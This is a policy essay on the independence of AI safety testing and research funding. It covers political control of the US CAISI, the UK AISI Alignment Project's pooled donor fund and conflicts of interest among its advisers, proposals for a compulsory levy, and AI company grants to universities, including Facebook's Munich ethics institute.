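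The accounts even disagree about whether Burns had started the job. Mitchell describes him as still going through the hiring process, while Transformer reports that he had been in the job for four days. In both accounts, politicians replaced the head of a testing body before his work there could have given them a reason to.

One can reasonably argue that a recent Anthropic employee shouldn't oversee tests of Anthropic's models. The department could have made that argument, or asked Burns to stay out of decisions about his former employers, but it didn't mention a conflict of interest in its stated reason. If the press accounts are right, the White House objected because it was in a dispute with Anthropic, and such a dispute is a poor basis for a rule about impartial testing.

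His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, although the department's April statement, as Mitchell quoted it, had simply called him the next director. Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in as NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

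Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August that public reporting indicated the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall (Khanna, 2026). The evidence that it ousted Fall is much weaker. Axios and MeriTalk both describe a resignation, and neither mentions pressure from the White House.

### The halt in publication

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It required the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Senator Budd's office (2026) noted that the order also let the NSA's director decide when to share these assessments with developers and researchers.

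About a week later, the Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. The White House had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued testing models internally.

The White House did not give the Journal a detailed defence. A spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. One possible argument for secrecy is that a report on which model is best at breaking into networks could help criminals. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted that the NSA's expertise mattered but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because open findings help other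 researchers and warn American businesses about insecure Chinese models.

Despite the halt, the centre published two reports on Chinese models in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model as probably the most capable open-weight system at its launch. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was a joint report with the British institute. AP dates Congress's questions about the missing reports to August, but Budd had written in June, before either report appeared.

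Khanna complained that even the reports on Chinese models had become less informative. Citing press coverage, he wrote that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in those models, although the White House's AI Action Plan had called for such work. This omission is hard to explain as a security measure, and it doesn't obviously benefit American companies.

Companies could still quote CAISI while officials were stopping it from publishing its assessments. When the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's new models after about two weeks, Anthropic said that CAISI researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Anthropic's account may well have been accurate, but the public had to rely on the company for the result, and companies are unlikely to volunteer bad results.

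The White House has also kept its August framework for voluntary model reviews private and wouldn't say whether it would release the text, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

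### Reporting to the White House

AP reported, citing two former officials, that CAISI informally reports to the White House, but it did not identify the office involved. The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions and instead described wider plans, including a new Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

Supporters of the change have a point, because CAISI played a small part in the decisions on Mythos and Fable, and good tests are of limited use if nobody with authority reads the results. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objects that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for discretion and secrecy. He told AP that this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

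The arrangement's informality is itself a problem. Congress knows whom to question when a reporting line is formal. Under this arrangement, an adviser might be able to ask CAISI to soften a finding without leaving a record. Neither AP nor the critics it quotes cite a case of this happening.

### When ministers want the industry to succeed

A minister who wants the same outcome as a company can put pressure on an institute even if the company has never paid or spoken to it. For example, a minister who has promised jobs and investment has reason to dislike a finding that would delay a launch.

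CAISI's official priorities show how this can happen. The list that NIST gave its advisers in March 2026 begins with spreading AI through the American economy, then making other countries more willing to adopt American AI. Vice President JD Vance had signalled this emphasis a year earlier, when he told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). DSIT's mixed role in Britain has a parallel in Canada, where the AI minister, Evan Solomon, is also responsible for an agency that promotes economic development in southern Ontario.

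The events of 2026 only partly fit this explanation. The Journal described the halt in publication as part of a push by Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to give security more weight in testing. OpenAI had urged officials to preserve CAISI's power. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House, gave the loudest warnings on the industry's behalf, and he was worried about overzealous testing by any agency. The administration also did not defer to Anthropic, whose products it restricted.

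There is good evidence that politicians controlled CAISI's leadership and publications, but little evidence so far that they used this control to help the industry as a whole. The same control could hurt a company that has fallen out with the government, so a developer in that position might reasonably hesitate to hand over an unreleased model, even to testers it trusts.

### Proposals and objections

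Most proposals in Congress would write CAISI into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would make its present duties statutory and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House spending rules allowed. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted a more ambitious bill, the Great American AI Act, with $100 million for CAISI. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and would have it license private auditors. AI companies would have to hire an auditor but could ignore its recommendations.

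The larger bill stalled before its sponsors introduced it, because most Democrats thought its limits on state AI laws went too far. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five Democratic senators have separately called for a law setting out a public framework for model testing. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should improve a bill's chances, but Trump could veto it.

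A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, but nobody would have to follow its advice unless the statute also gave the centre new powers. The smaller bill mostly preserves what CAISI does now. Legislators would also have to define the centre's duties loosely enough for testers to keep up with the technology, which would leave more to the minister's discretion.

Even a legal duty to publish can fail to keep reports public. US law requires the Pentagon's weapons testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to put its annual reports to Congress online. In 2026 the office moved the whole collection, including reports that had been public for years, behind a login that requires a Defense Department card, according to Army Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said that adversaries could use AI to piece together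 American weaknesses from the reports. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had earlier ordered cuts of about 74 per cent to the office's staff and nearly 80 per cent to its budget.

The duty did have some value, because Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross could cite it when they demanded an explanation. Khanna could cite only a line in a policy document when he asked about CAISI. But a duty to publish works poorly if the government can ignore it for months or leave the office too small to write the reports.

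In AI, such a duty would also conflict with legitimate reasons for secrecy. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could be dangerous, and companies might hold back information if they expected it to be published. One answer is a public summary with a classified annex, the format the five senators requested for the administration's reply to their letter. An official whose policy the findings might call into question should probably not be the one who decides what goes in the annex.

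A fixed term for the director, with dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, would have made it much harder to remove Burns. The main objection is that voters hold a government responsible for its institutes, so ministers need to be able to replace a failing director. The protection could just as easily keep in place a director who is too close to the companies. American law is another obstacle, because in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The courts might treat the director of a small centre inside NIST differently, since that post ranks much lower.

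A fixed term also does not ensure that the post is filled. The federal cybersecurity agency has had no Senate-confirmed director at any point in Trump's second term, according to CyberScoop's *Trump picks Palantir’s LoSapio to head CISA*. If Congress gave CAISI's director a protected term but also required Senate confirmation, the centre could spend years under acting heads who lack that protection.

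Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because Commerce's job of promoting growth can conflict with safety. A department with a security mission might take dangerous findings more seriously, but it would probably publish fewer of them, since analysts told the Journal that CAISI could share its work partly because it was a civilian body. The Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so a move there would put CAISI under another department that does business with the companies it tests.

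## Pooled funds that stand between companies and researchers

A pooled fund should stop any one company from rewarding a friendly researcher or cutting off a critical one, because its donors don't choose the recipients. AISI launched the Alignment Project, one of the largest such funds for AI safety, in July 2025. How well it protects researchers depends on who writes its research questions, who reviews the applications and which funder signs the grant agreement.

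### Who pays, and in what form

The fund began with just over £15 million. Its public backers included AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and two British research funders, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its industry backers were Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The other backers were Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund.

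OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, along with the Australian government's AI safety institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. An additional £12 million brought the total to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), according to its announcement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. That is roughly 21 per cent of the fund and almost half of the money added in February. AISI's announcements don't include figures for Anthropic or Microsoft, so outsiders can't work out how much of the fund comes from AI companies in total.

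AWS offered up to £5 million in credits for its cloud computers, according to CIFAR. The announcements don't make clear whether the fund's £27 million includes these credits. If it includes the full £5 million, OpenAI's share of the remaining £22 million is about 25 per cent. OpenAI and AWS together would then account for about 39 per cent of the fund, before counting Anthropic and Microsoft.

Credits are also worth less to a researcher than the same amount of cash, because they can't pay a salary. Cloud credits at least let a researcher run open-weight models from any developer, but the project also offers API credits, which pay for queries to a particular company's models and have little other use.

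A start-up that applies may receive an investment in exchange for a stake in the business, instead of a grant. AI companies are the most likely customers for a commercial alignment product, so such a start-up has a reason to stay on good terms with them even if none of them selected it for funding.

The money is only partly pooled. Canada's contribution, up to 1 million Canadian dollars, is reserved for Canadian research, and the four projects that Brooks describes joined through CIFAR's own programme. UK AISI warned applicants in *How to apply* that funders other than DSIT might issue grant agreements with different terms. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that runs research programmes for donors, is helping administer OpenAI's grant. OpenAI hasn't said whether that includes signing agreements with researchers or only handling payments.

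### How the fund chose its projects

UK AISI set the research priorities in *Our priority research areas*. Its two main questions are how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Under these, AISI listed narrower problems for each discipline, from the most theoretical to the most practical. It said some areas had more detail because it or its collaborators had already worked on them.

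AISI also suggested that applicants look for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Anthropic is a donor, so it could influence what people proposed even though it had no formal part in writing the priorities. Applicants did not have to use these lists, and AISI accepted proposals on topics outside its own list.

In the first application, teams had 500 words to describe the problem and a proposed solution. AISI's Research Sponsors, experts assigned to guide projects, judged these applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and whether the team could deliver. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101.

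Each shortlisted team then had about a month to write a full proposal with help from a Research Sponsor, who advised on methods, risks and budget. A separate panel reviewed the proposal, and a Selection Board made the funding decisions. The sponsor could not sit on the panel, to prevent "advocacy bias", according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

Sixty projects won grants, about 7 per cent of the applications but 59 per cent of the shortlist. More than nine in ten rejections therefore came at the first stage, when AISI's own sponsors reviewed the applications. The independent panel chose among proposals that AISI had already selected and helped to improve. This keeps most of the power away from company donors but concentrates it in an institute that needs those same companies for access to their models.

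Donors kept some role in reviewing applications. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* states that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Applicants also had to let AISI and its partners process the data in their forms and carry out background checks. Neither provision excludes AI companies.

A company donor could therefore read the unpublished plans of academics who study its products, some of whom it might also want to hire. It could then direct its own money to the proposals it liked best. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or any other company has done this. Funders have ordinary reasons to want to see applications, and a charity or public body may have a legal duty to check how it spends its money. AISI could meet that need by letting companies see only the final list of awards.

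OpenAI says its money did not influence selection and only let the fund support more projects that reviewers had already vetted. The timing supports this, because teams had to submit their full proposals by mid-October 2025, four months before OpenAI announced its grant. They are therefore unlikely to have written them to please OpenAI. But the timing doesn't show how AISI chose which vetted projects to fund with the extra money.

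AISI's guidance didn't name the members of the panel or the Selection Board, so applicants had no easy way to find out whether a donor's employee would judge their proposals.

### Conditions on the grants

A successful team signs an agreement and receives its money monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones. The team typically has a monthly call with its Research Sponsor. This arrangement gives academics regular advice from a specialist, but it also gives AISI a good deal of influence over the work. If a team can't finish, the funder may stop paying or ask for some of the money back.

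The publication rules are weaker than one would expect from a fund designed to protect independence. When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, UK AISI said any restrictions would depend on the type of project and the funding source, and told them to check any requirements with the funder before releasing results. Projects backed by investors might face further limits to protect commercial or sensitive information.

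Some restrictions on publishing are reasonable, for example on a paper that explains how to make a model conceal its aims. But two researchers in the same programme could have different rights to publish depending on which donor's money they received. A standard clause guaranteeing publication, with a narrow exception for dangerous details, would give them the same rights.

Progress reports and the final report go to the Alignment Project team. The guidance for applicants doesn't promise donors an early look at the findings, though a donor that issues its own agreement could ask for one.

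Researchers own whatever they invent with the money, but they must grant the project a free worldwide licence to use it, which the project can pass on to others. So AISI could in principle let OpenAI or Anthropic use a new safety method at no charge. That may well be desirable, since an alignment technique does little good if the companies building the most capable models can't use it. It also means a company can benefit from its donation without choosing any of the recipients.

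### The advisers and their outside posts

Seven experts advise the fund:

- Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who founded the nonprofit LawZero
- Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
- Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the University of California, Berkeley
- Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University
- Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research
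- Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind
- Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist and neuroscientist at New York University

According to UK AISI, the advisers "guide the direction and research focus" of the project, while the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes the project as led by the board. Neither describes the advisers as voting on individual grants. They are more likely to influence the fund's research questions than who receives the money.

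Kolter is the clearest test of how the fund handles company ties, because he also sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety and security committee. He was advising the Alignment Project when it launched, months before OpenAI became a donor, so OpenAI's donation did not get him the role. Since February 2026, however, he has helped oversee a donor while advising the fund that receives its money. AISI's website and the government's press release list only his university post.

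AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards. Its guidance doesn't explain what counts as a conflict or what someone with one must do, and it contains no rule for advisers, so the published terms wouldn't require Kolter to recuse himself. He may do so in practice, since boards often settle such matters privately.

There is a good case for keeping him on the board. He is a leading researcher on the security of AI models, and he probably knows from his work with OpenAI which safety problems are most pressing. Requiring him to leave the room would work for a decision about one grant, but it would be hard to do for a discussion of research priorities, because nearly every topic in alignment affects OpenAI. At the least, AISI could easily list his OpenAI post next to his name.

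Board members have ties to a donor and a grant recipient as well as to AI companies. Schmidt Sciences (2025), a donor to the project, identified Kolter as one of its grantees and said it had also supported Bengio's research. LawZero, which Bengio founded, then won one of the 60 grants, for an AI system that it hopes will be safe by design. When AISI announced the award, it named him as LawZero's founder but did not mention that he advises the fund. There is no sign that he influenced the decision, but a published rule on when advisers must stand aside would have made it easier for AISI to show that he hadn't.

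### What would happen if OpenAI left

A donor that provides 21 per cent of a fund may have more or less than 21 per cent of the control. Canada contributes much less than OpenAI, but the Canadian programme can reserve its money for Canadian projects, which gives it more direct control than OpenAI if OpenAI has no say over awards. A donor with a veto would have more control than either, even if its contribution were very small.

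The average award in the first round was about £450,000, so OpenAI's grant would pay for roughly 12 average projects. If OpenAI had withdrawn before the awards, the fund could have supported about 48 projects instead of 60. If the contracts let OpenAI pay in instalments, a later withdrawal could leave some researchers without funding partway through their projects. Their funding would be safe if OpenAI had already given the full amount to an administrator.

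The fund had raised £15 million before OpenAI joined, so it could survive without the company. But OpenAI's possible withdrawal would still matter to AISI if it hoped to run another round of the same size. Even without a threat from OpenAI, AISI's staff would know that a grant the company disliked might cost them a fifth of their budget.

A decision that offended OpenAI might offend the other companies too. For instance, a large grant for research on how governments could restrict new models might also make Anthropic and Microsoft reconsider their support. For such decisions, the companies' combined share of the funding measures the fund's dependence better than the largest donor's share does, but AISI hasn't published the combined share.

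### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 the government said a second round would open in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and said the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". AISI expected to offer other academic grants and gave no reason for the change. A break with the companies seems unlikely, because AISI still listed OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic among the fund's backers.

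Staff departures may have contributed. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, founded a nonprofit called Resolution in 2026 with two colleagues from the alignment team and researchers from Timaeus, another alignment group. The AISI team had run the Alignment Project, according to Resolution's launch announcement, and more of its members were due to join Resolution. Neither organisation has publicly connected the departures to the missing round.

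AISI has run smaller grant programmes than the Alignment Project, which could provide £1 million to a researcher. AISI's Challenge Fund offered up to £200,000 per project for work on AI safety and security, and an earlier programme supported 20 projects on risks to wider society, according to UK AISI's *Grants*.

Resolution announced a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's first round. About a third of it depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it needs. People who used to run a fund with many donors have moved to Resolution, whose only funder for now is Coefficient Giving.

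Their new funder, Coefficient Giving, doesn't build AI models, and Resolution gave independence as a reason for not joining a company. Its founders wrote that if they found only obstacles to making AI safe, it would be "easier to be loud from the outside". But they still depend on a single donor's judgement, and a researcher who fell out with Coefficient Giving would have fewer alternative funders than one supported by a pool of several donors.

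Philanthropic money may not stay separate from company money for long. Resolution expects a large inflow from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. Safety researchers could then receive money that comes from AI companies' success without any company being listed as a donor.

### The companies' own fund

AI companies set up an earlier pooled fund themselves. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. That October, they and several philanthropic donors announced its AI Safety Fund, with initial commitments of more than $10 million, a little over a quarter of what the Alignment Project later raised. The fund's calls for proposals have covered biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents.

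The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit with no stake in AI models, originally administered the fund. The institute has since closed, and the forum, whose members build AI models, now manages the fund itself.

The forum can still ask outside experts to review applications, and has good reason to, because grants that looked like favours would do little for its members' reputations. But the forum decides how the review process works, and its members could change that process. This situation did not require any company to plan it, because the separation between donors and recipients depended on a small nonprofit staying open, and the companies had not arranged for another independent body to replace it.

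The Alignment Project is better protected in this respect because AISI has its own public budget and could continue without company donations. However, a change of government could end the project. The AI Safety Fund doesn't need a minister's approval and could carry on for as long as the companies wanted.

### Interests that all the donors share

Pooling protects a researcher best when the dispute is with a single company. If an Alignment Project grantee published a paper that embarrassed OpenAI, OpenAI could punish the grantee through the fund only by persuading AISI to act, and the other donors might object. A company that had made the grant directly could decline to renew it.

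Pooling offers much less protection when all the companies want the same thing. They are unlikely to object to research that makes models easier to control, since that would also make them easier to sell. They might be less enthusiastic about research into whether the industry should slow down or pay for the harm its products cause. A fund can neglect such topics without rejecting a single application, because researchers tend to propose what they think a funder wants.

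The Alignment Project's criteria slightly favour the companies. The programme asks applicants to consider how their work fits "industry or regulatory needs", and its stated aim is to find ways of reducing the risks from misaligned systems. A study of how companies decide to release a model fits these criteria less well, though AISI did accept proposals on governance and policy if they matched its priorities.

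AISI highlighted three of the 60 winning projects. One is LawZero's, another uses economic theory to design rules and incentives for AI systems, and the third tries to make the results of training more predictable. All three could be valuable, and none seems likely to embarrass a donor, though the economics project also aims to give policymakers tools for governing AI, which companies might not always welcome. AISI chose these three for publicity, so they may not be representative of the other 57.

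Researchers also have to think about their next grant, because a two-year award protects them for only two years and they may then have to apply to the same few funders. The cancelled round makes this worse, because a team that expected to reapply to the Alignment Project might now have to ask a company for money directly.

### A compulsory levy

A government could prevent donors from withdrawing by requiring large AI developers to pay for independent research. It might charge them a percentage of their revenue, or of what they spend on computing power, and give the money to a research council. A levy of 0.1 per cent on a company with revenue of $20 billion would raise $20 million a year, nearly three times OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project.

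Britain already has a levy of this kind for gambling. Since April 2025, licensed operators have had to pay towards research on gambling harm, as well as prevention and treatment. The levy replaced a system of voluntary donations. UKRI, one of the Alignment Project's backers, is responsible for the research money. In the United States, carmakers and the government both fund the Health Effects Institute, but the carmakers contribute voluntarily.

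A levy has an advantage over donations because a company would have to keep paying after an unfavourable study, and researchers would know this when they chose what to work on. Companies also couldn't present the payment as generosity or use it to be listed as supporters of the fund.

One objection is that a levy would replace dependence on companies with dependence on ministers. The finance ministry might keep some of the money, or a minister might restrict what researchers could study. The American government's treatment of CAISI shows that this concern is realistic. A law could lessen the risk by reserving the money for research and giving the grant-making body's members fixed terms, though a later parliament could change the law.

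Companies might also respond to a levy by giving researchers fewer credits and less early access to models, since the levy wouldn't cover these. A company that had just received a large bill might decide it had done enough, leaving researchers with more money but fewer models to study. A government could also require access, but that would need a much more ambitious law.

Deciding who should pay would also be hard. A charge on revenue would miss a developer that gives its models away, even if those models were dangerous. A charge on computing power would include that developer, but it might also fall on a university or a start-up that trained one large model. A threshold would exempt small organisations, but it would give companies just above it a reason to rearrange their accounts to fall below it.

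Britain's most serious difficulty may be that most leading developers are American. It could impose a levy on their British sales, but Washington might treat this as a tax on American technology and retaliate. The White House has already shown that it can interrupt AISI's access to new models, so a levy meant to free British researchers from company money could reduce the access the institute needs to test those companies' products.

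## Direct company money for university research

When a company pays a university directly, there is no intermediary between donor and researcher, so the researcher's protection depends on the terms of the award. Such funding was common before the current AI boom. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) examined the computer science departments of MIT, Toronto, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 professors with identifiable funding sources, 77 had received money directly from a large technology company.

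The share was slightly higher, 19 of 33, among professors who had recently published on AI ethics or AI's effects on society. Counting past jobs and support during graduate school raised that to 32 of 33. These figures count a single old grant the same as a laboratory that depends on company money. They show that a university would struggle to find experts with no company ties, but not how many experts depend on a company now.

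### What each kind of award lets a company do

The table gives the usual terms. Individual agreements vary a good deal.

| Form | Who picks the topic | Who owns the results | Company review of papers | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | The researcher, within a broad purpose | The university or researcher | None | The donor decides, and owes no explanation |
| Sponsored research agreement | Both sides, in a written plan | Usually the university, with licence options for the company | Often 30 to 90 days | A new or extended contract |
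| Consortium membership | Professors, with advice or votes from members | Usually the university, with licences for members | Often an early look | Members can leave, usually each year |
| Funded institute or chair | The director or professor | The university | Depends on the contract | None for an endowment, otherwise a fixed end date |
| Student fellowship | The student and supervisor, but the company picks the student | Depends on university rules | Usually none | Short, and sometimes not renewable |

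A sponsored research agreement gives the company the clearest rights over a paper. Stanford's policy on openness in research permits a short delay in publication, usually no more than 90 days, for sponsor comments or a patent application. It permits this only if there is no reason at the outset to expect the sponsor to suppress the paper or insist on changing its substance.

Ninety days is a long time in AI, though not in most fields, and a sponsor could use the full period every time without breaking the rule.

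Some standard contracts give the company much more control. The British government's Lambert toolkit contains model agreements for universities and businesses. Most let the university publish after the company has had time to object, but under the one for contract research, the company owns the results and the university needs the company's permission to publish. Those terms may suit routine work, such as testing a component for a manufacturer, but a researcher studying whether the sponsor's model is dangerous could not accept them and remain independent.

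Members of an industry consortium pay a fee, often yearly, to support a group of professors. No single member controls the research, but members advise on what to study next. They also commonly meet the students and hear about results early, which may be their main reason for paying. If all the members build AI models, their shared interests limit the choice of topics, as they do in a pooled fund.

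A researcher with an endowed chair depends less on the donor than one at an institute with fixed-term funding. A company that endows a chair gives the university all the money at the start. The university invests it, and the professor's salary no longer depends on what the donor thinks. If a company funds an institute for five years, everyone hired with the money knows when it will run out.

Fellowships are small and rarely give the company any formal say over a thesis. The pressure on a student comes from the job market, because the company that paid for the fellowship may also be where the student most hopes to work.

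### Why a department may prefer a gift

Universities add a charge for overhead, also called indirect costs, to research contracts to pay for buildings, electricity, libraries and administrators. Gifts usually carry a much smaller charge, which gives professors a strong reason to ask for a gift instead.

Suppose an AI company offers a Stanford professor $500,000 in total. Stanford's overhead rate for research on campus was 54 per cent of direct costs in 2025, so under a contract the professor would have about $325,000 to spend on research and the other $175,000 would go to overhead. Stanford's infrastructure charge on gifts is 8 per cent, so a gift of the same size would leave about $460,000. The extra $135,000 or so could employ a postdoctoral researcher for a year or more. The gap would often be narrower, because universities exempt some costs from the overhead calculation, including student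 tuition and expensive equipment.

The university's central administration may view gifts less favorably. A laboratory uses the same electricity however it is funded, but a gift covers less of that cost, so the university has to pay more of it from other sources.

Gifts help protect independence because the company can't demand a result or delay a paper. But the company also hasn't promised further money, so a professor who wants a second gift has to keep the donor happy without written terms for what that involves. A contract at least commits the company to a plan and a payment schedule, though many contracts let either side end the project early with notice. A professor with permanent employment and several funders is probably safer with gifts. A young researcher who depends on one company might be better off with a long contract that includes a firm right to publish.

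### What AI companies have offered

OpenAI made nearly all the choices in its Superalignment Fast Grants programme. In December 2023 it announced $10 million, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. University laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs.

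OpenAI chose the themes and the recipients. Its topics included interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and how a weak system can supervise a stronger one. It welcomed people new to the field and promised decisions within four weeks of the February 2024 deadline. This speed benefited applicants, since public research funders often take many months.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, five months after announcing the grants. Researchers who had planned their work around that team's questions could finish their projects, but they had lost the people most likely to care about the results or argue for another round of grants. A company can drop a research topic for internal reasons unrelated to anything an academic published, and the effect on the academic is much the same as if the publications had been the reason.

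OpenAI's next large university programme, NextGenAI, had a different purpose. It began in March 2025 with $50 million in grants, computing funds and access to OpenAI's models for 15 institutions, including Harvard, MIT, Oxford and the California State University system. OpenAI named the partners at the launch instead of holding an open competition. An equal split would give each institution about $3.3 million, some of it as OpenAI's own services.

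Most of the projects announced at NextGenAI's launch used AI for purposes other than safety research. Oxford planned to digitise material in the Bodleian Library, and Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital hoped to diagnose rare diseases faster. This work is useful, but NextGenAI shouldn't count as safety funding just because it supports universities and its funder also funds safety research.

Amazon gave up more control in its programme with the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the government agency that funds much of American basic science. In 2019 each committed $10 million over three years to research on fairness in AI. The NSF chose the projects through its own peer review, with no involvement from Amazon, so a professor who criticised Amazon's products could still win a grant.

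Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, still objected, arguing in *Nature* that the agency was lending Amazon the legitimacy of its review process and weakening public research as a counterweight to industry. His objection concerns the choice of subject, since peer reviewers can protect the competition between proposals on fairness but had no say in whether fairness was the question about Amazon that most needed public money. But fairness was an uncomfortable subject for Amazon, which was then facing criticism over its facial recognition software.

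Anthropic's fellowships are unusually close to the company compared with other current programmes. For its 2026 cohorts, Anthropic offered fellows $3,850 a week for four months, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows work on safety topics with mentors, mostly from Anthropic, and aim to publish a paper. A doctoral student might learn more this way than from a small grant, because the mentors know the models well. But Anthropic chooses both the fellows and the mentors, and no university contract limits what it can ask of fellows.

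Google's Academic Research Awards, which began in 2024, are more conventional. They are unrestricted gifts, typically of up to $100,000, for proposals on themes that Google announces, which have included safety and privacy. Google does not restrict how the money is spent, but it chooses the themes and the winning proposals, and a professor who departs completely from the proposal can hardly expect to win again.

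### Facebook and the Munich institute

In January 2019 Facebook (now Meta) promised $7.5 million (about €6.5 million) over five years for a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). TUM called the money a "financial gift". The dispute that followed is unusually well documented, partly because a member of the Bavarian parliament repeatedly asked about it.

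Quiñonero Candela, a director at Facebook, announced the grant in the post *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* (2019). He promised that the institute would be independent but also offered Facebook's "industry perspective on academic research proposals", which he thought would make them more practical. Researchers are most open to influence at this stage, while they are still writing proposals.

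Facebook and the university both described limits on the company's influence over the institute. A Facebook spokesperson said the institute wouldn't have to report to the company on what it studied or published (Williams, 2019, *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence of a pioneering new*). The university said its researchers could ignore Facebook's advice and that the company would have no seat on the institute's advisory boards.

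Christoph Lütge, the business ethics professor who would run the institute, gave the fullest defence in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions*. He said he had "clear statements" in writing that the institute could spend the money on any research it liked, and that he wouldn't have taken part otherwise. The money would pay for doctoral students and postdocs, not permanent professors. Lütge argued that this made the institute less likely to feel pressure to seek more money from Facebook, and therefore to avoid antagonising it.

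He had a point about the institute's finances, since the university wouldn't have to keep paying professors after Facebook left. But it would give the work to the people with the least job security, many of whom would soon be looking for jobs in a field where Facebook was a major employer.

Some critics worried about the effect on the research. Julia Powles, then at the University of Western Australia, told Williams that some of the hardest ethical questions in AI were about Facebook itself, whose business she described as targeting people through constant surveillance. Others thought Facebook had already benefited from the grant. Köver (2019), in *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert*, called it successful marketing and noted how widely the German press had reported it. On that view, Facebook would have improved its image for little money even if the institute were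 fully independent.

Lütge didn't really deny the second charge. He called the arrangement a win for both sides and saw nothing wrong with a company improving its reputation if the research also made algorithms fairer or safer. He added that Facebook couldn't just hand over the money and ignore the findings, but he cited nothing that obliged the company to act on them.

The contract remained private. In January, Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government how the university would protect the institute's independence. The science ministry replied that Facebook could not exert influence, citing the university's fundraising code and a planned independent advisory board (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 23. Januar 2019*, 2019).

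In July Osgyan asked for the wording of the contract, and the ministry admitted that it didn't have the exact text (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019*, 2019). It still said it had no concerns and, relying on what the university had told it, repeated that Facebook could have no influence. The ministry had reason to be cautious about interfering, because German universities decide for themselves whether to accept company money, but it gave these assurances without having read the contract.

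One term did become public when Christian Kreiss, a professor at Aalen University and an early critic of the grant, reported in *Der Tagesspiegel* that the university needed Facebook's written approval before it could appoint a different director. At the institute's official opening in October 2019, the university had described the donation as "not subject to any conditions or expectations" in a press release carried by AIwire (*TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Officially Opened*, 2019). If Kreiss is right, that description was wrong on an important point.

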